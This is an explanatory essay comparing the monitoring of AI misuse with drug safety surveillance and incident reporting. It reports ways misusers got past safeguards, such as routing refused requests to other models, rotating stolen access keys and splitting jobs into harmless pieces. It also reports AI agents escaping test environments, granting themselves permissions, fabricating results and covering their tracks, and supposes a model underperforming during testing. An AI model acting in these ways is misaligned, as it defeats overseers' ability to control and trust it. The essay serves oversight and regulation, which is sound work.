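One group in Yemen used several copies of Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It assigned one copy to write the code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

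Another operation ran more than 20 dating apps with over 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude wrote the personas' messages, while other companies' models made profile pictures and suggested replies for paid human workers. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

The investigation of the chikungunya project shows the limits of a ban. The people running the service returned within days and were using new identities within weeks. They had already set up the service to send requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. They later added a test that failed if a forbidden biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because they had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals.

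These cases show that misuse happens and how it works, but not how common it is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical. Its one broader figure comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The report also can't show how much misuse Anthropic missed. The company found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The stronger safeguards on those models may have kept misusers away, or misusers may have hidden better. As with any null result, readers need to know whether the search could have found misuse.

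A developer could measure how much misuse its monitoring misses by hiring people to pose as misusers. Suppose they open 40 accounts and the monitoring team, which doesn't know which accounts are fake, catches 12, missing 70%. If it also caught 30 real cases, the true number might be around 100. This estimate is rough because real misusers may be better or worse at hiding than the hired ones, but it would be the first step towards an AI equivalent of the 94% figure for side effects.

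### What each company can see

| | Drug on sale | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company learns of harm | Reports from doctors and patients, and studies | Requests and answers, as well as outside reports | Outside reports |
| Main reason it misses cases | Nobody connects the harm to the drug or reports it | Users hide their identity or purpose | Most use happens on other people's computers |
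| Fastest way to stop the harm | Warn doctors and recall the drug | Ban the account or switch off the model | None that reaches existing copies |

Developers can directly monitor how their hosted models are used, which gives them an advantage over drug surveillance. They can see failed attempts at misuse as well as successful ones, and they can act before anyone gets hurt. But unlike patients harmed by a drug, many misusers work hard to deceive the company monitoring them.

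Some people who misuse models steal customers' access keys, the codes that let software use a model. Anthropic reports that one political hacker used stolen keys to run a campaign for a month. The requests appeared to come from the keys' owners, and the hacker's software rotated among the keys so that its traffic blended in with theirs.

Others split a job into harmless-looking pieces. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to get price quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents. Each request was mundane, but all were part of a scheme to evade European trade controls. Investigators can sometimes connect pieces sent from one account, but this is much harder if the person sends each piece to a different AI company or runs the most suspicious ones on an open-weight model at home.

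Developers could find more of these cases by sharing information. Drug companies all report to the FDA, which can combine their reports, but AI developers decide what to share and with whom. A public body could collect the details of banned accounts and look for matches. It would need strict rules about who could see the data. It would also need a way to correct mistakes, since one company's false alarm could otherwise get an innocent person banned everywhere.

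Privacy also limits what a developer can see. Some businesses use services with zero data retention, so nobody stores their requests. Zero retention protects trade secrets and medical records, but the service behind the chikungunya project used it to hide its customers' work. Anthropic now thinks developers need to keep some data and verify users before they can safely offer their most advanced biology abilities.

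A compromise modeled on Sentinel would leave the data with the customer. A large business could store its own records, run the developer's misuse classifiers on them, and send back only totals and serious alerts. That could work for a hospital or a bank with a reputation to protect, but not for a reseller that is itself breaking the rules, so the developer would still have to check who its customers are.

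### Which incidents developers must report

A 2023 proposal by an American advisory committee on AI, cited by Carpenter and Ezell, called for a reporting system for AI like the FDA's. California and the EU now have narrower versions:

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rule | A serious event that the label doesn't list | 15 days after the company first hears of it | FDA |
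| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery | State emergency services office |
| California's SB 53, urgent cases | Any of these incidents that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
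| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

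The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table come from the voluntary code, which also requires developers to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

California's definition leaves out most near misses. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Yemeni group's work on missiles probably didn't have to be reported, because nobody is known to have been hurt. An AI agent's break-in to another company's computers may not have to be reported either, unless the agent also deceives its developer. Ziosi expects such incidents to become more frequent and argues that California will need to make sure the government receives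 enough information about the serious ones.

California could borrow the drug rule's idea of an unexpected event, using a developer's system card in place of the drug label. If the card concludes that a model can't meaningfully help with a certain kind of attack, and someone then gets such help, the developer would have 15 days to report it, even if the attack failed. The developer could report misuse that the card already describes as a quarterly count, so that routine fraud doesn't make the most informative cases harder to notice. Developers might respond by writing vague system cards that list every possible danger, so a regulator should treat a danger as expected only if the card estimates how capable the model is.

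California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, counted from when the developer discovers it, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realize that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A drug company's 15 days begin when it first hears of the event, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. An AI rule could likewise count the days from when a developer receives a credible complaint.

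### Finding out why an incident happened

METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions or made up results, and some tried to cover their tracks. The count depends on what the companies noticed and disclosed. Like the number of side effects reported to the FDA, it isn't a rate, so it can't show how often agents misbehave.

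METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically. It has also called for independent investigations, which The Decoder says would cover both what the agents did and why. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for causes in the model's training, for example by searching the training records for cases where training rewarded similar behaviour, or by retraining the model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

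Such an experiment would be impossible with a patient. It could show whether the developer's proposed fix would work, but it would be expensive for a large model. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

### Using misuse to check the original test

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, failed all 300 attempts at a hacking test. If the attempts were independent, its developer could rule out a success rate above about 1%. After release, the monitoring team finds a customer who used Heron and succeeded in three of ten attempts to break into similar networks. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of three or more successes in ten would be about one in 9,000, so the test almost certainly did not measure what this customer could do with Heron.

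A single success would mean much less if the customer had tried 500 times, because Heron could produce one with a success rate well below 1%. Investigators need to count the failures too, which they can do for a hosted model if the developer has kept the records. A drug regulator often has to guess how many people took a drug without harm, because people who feel fine don't report it.

The developer should then find out why the test missed the ability. The customer may have built a better scaffold or split the job into easier steps. Someone may have updated Heron since the test, or Heron may have held back during the test. The developer should rerun the test with the customer's method and, if the result changes, retest every other model that passed the old version. Until then, it should treat Heron as capable of hacking. Drug regulators similarly began asking for the heart-rhythm studies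 described earlier after drugs already on sale had disturbed patients' heartbeats.

Real cases are often harder to interpret. Anthropic's tests showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. In May 2026 the company found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The models helped plan experiments, analyse data and write up the work.

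Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical, so the case doesn't prove the tests wrong. But the company was judging its own tests. An outside biologist with access to the conversations could check whether the models had solved any problem they were supposed to be unable to solve.

Misuse can also reveal a danger that nobody was testing for. Alongside its report on misuse, Anthropic introduced new tests of whether its models can help develop conventional weapons or track people down from small pieces of information. It also added classifiers for weapons development. A regulator could require developers to review their list of tests after every serious case of misuse.

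### Harms that come too late to learn from

Monitoring drugs after release works because drugs usually harm people one at a time. Vioxx was withdrawn far too late, but its withdrawal still protected everyone who would have taken it later. If someone uses a model to start a pandemic, most of the harm may follow from that one event. Monitoring can stop such an attack only if it detects the preparations.

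Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that it will cause none in ten years, so a regulator that relaxed its rules after a quiet decade could be making a serious mistake. Regulators can learn more from blocked requests, failed attacks and near misses, which is a strong reason to require developers to report them.

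Drug regulation has a similar gap. The FDA can approve some drugs, such as anthrax treatments, based on animal studies because testing them on people would be unethical or impractical. It requires a follow-up study in patients, but companies can run it only in an emergency, so the study can stay pending indefinitely. The FDA accepts this uncertainty because such a drug might save lives when nothing else can. An AI developer that releases a model without strong evidence puts the risk on people who may not benefit from the model.

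The other limit is that nobody can recall downloaded weights. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, which is faster than any drug recall, but if it has published the weights, it can only ask people to stop using them. Recalled pills left in people's homes eventually get used up or expire, whereas a model's weights can last indefinitely, and anyone who has them can copy them.

Keeping the weights private doesn't fully solve this. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a secret distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even if the copied answers contain little about dangerous subjects. The copy doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards. The original developer could switch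 off its own model but couldn't remove those abilities from the copy.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could offer the model on its own servers for several months, watch for misuse, and cancel the open release if a serious case emerged. Even if it found no misuse, the developer would still need to test retrained versions before publishing the weights, because some misusers would wait for the download and others would retrain the model in ways that the hosted version doesn't allow.
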